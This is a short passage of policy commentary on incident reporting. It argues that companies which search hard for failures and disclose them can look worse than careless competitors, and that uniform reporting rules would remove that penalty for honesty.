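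The bigger problem is that some companies are more open than others. A company that looks hard for failures and reports 20 will seem more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't look and reports none. The honest company may then lose business to the careless one, which would give its managers a reason to look less hard. The public can't correct for this without knowing how hard each company looked. Rules that require every company to look for the same types of incident and report them in the same way would remove much of the penalty for honesty and make a report of no incidents informative.
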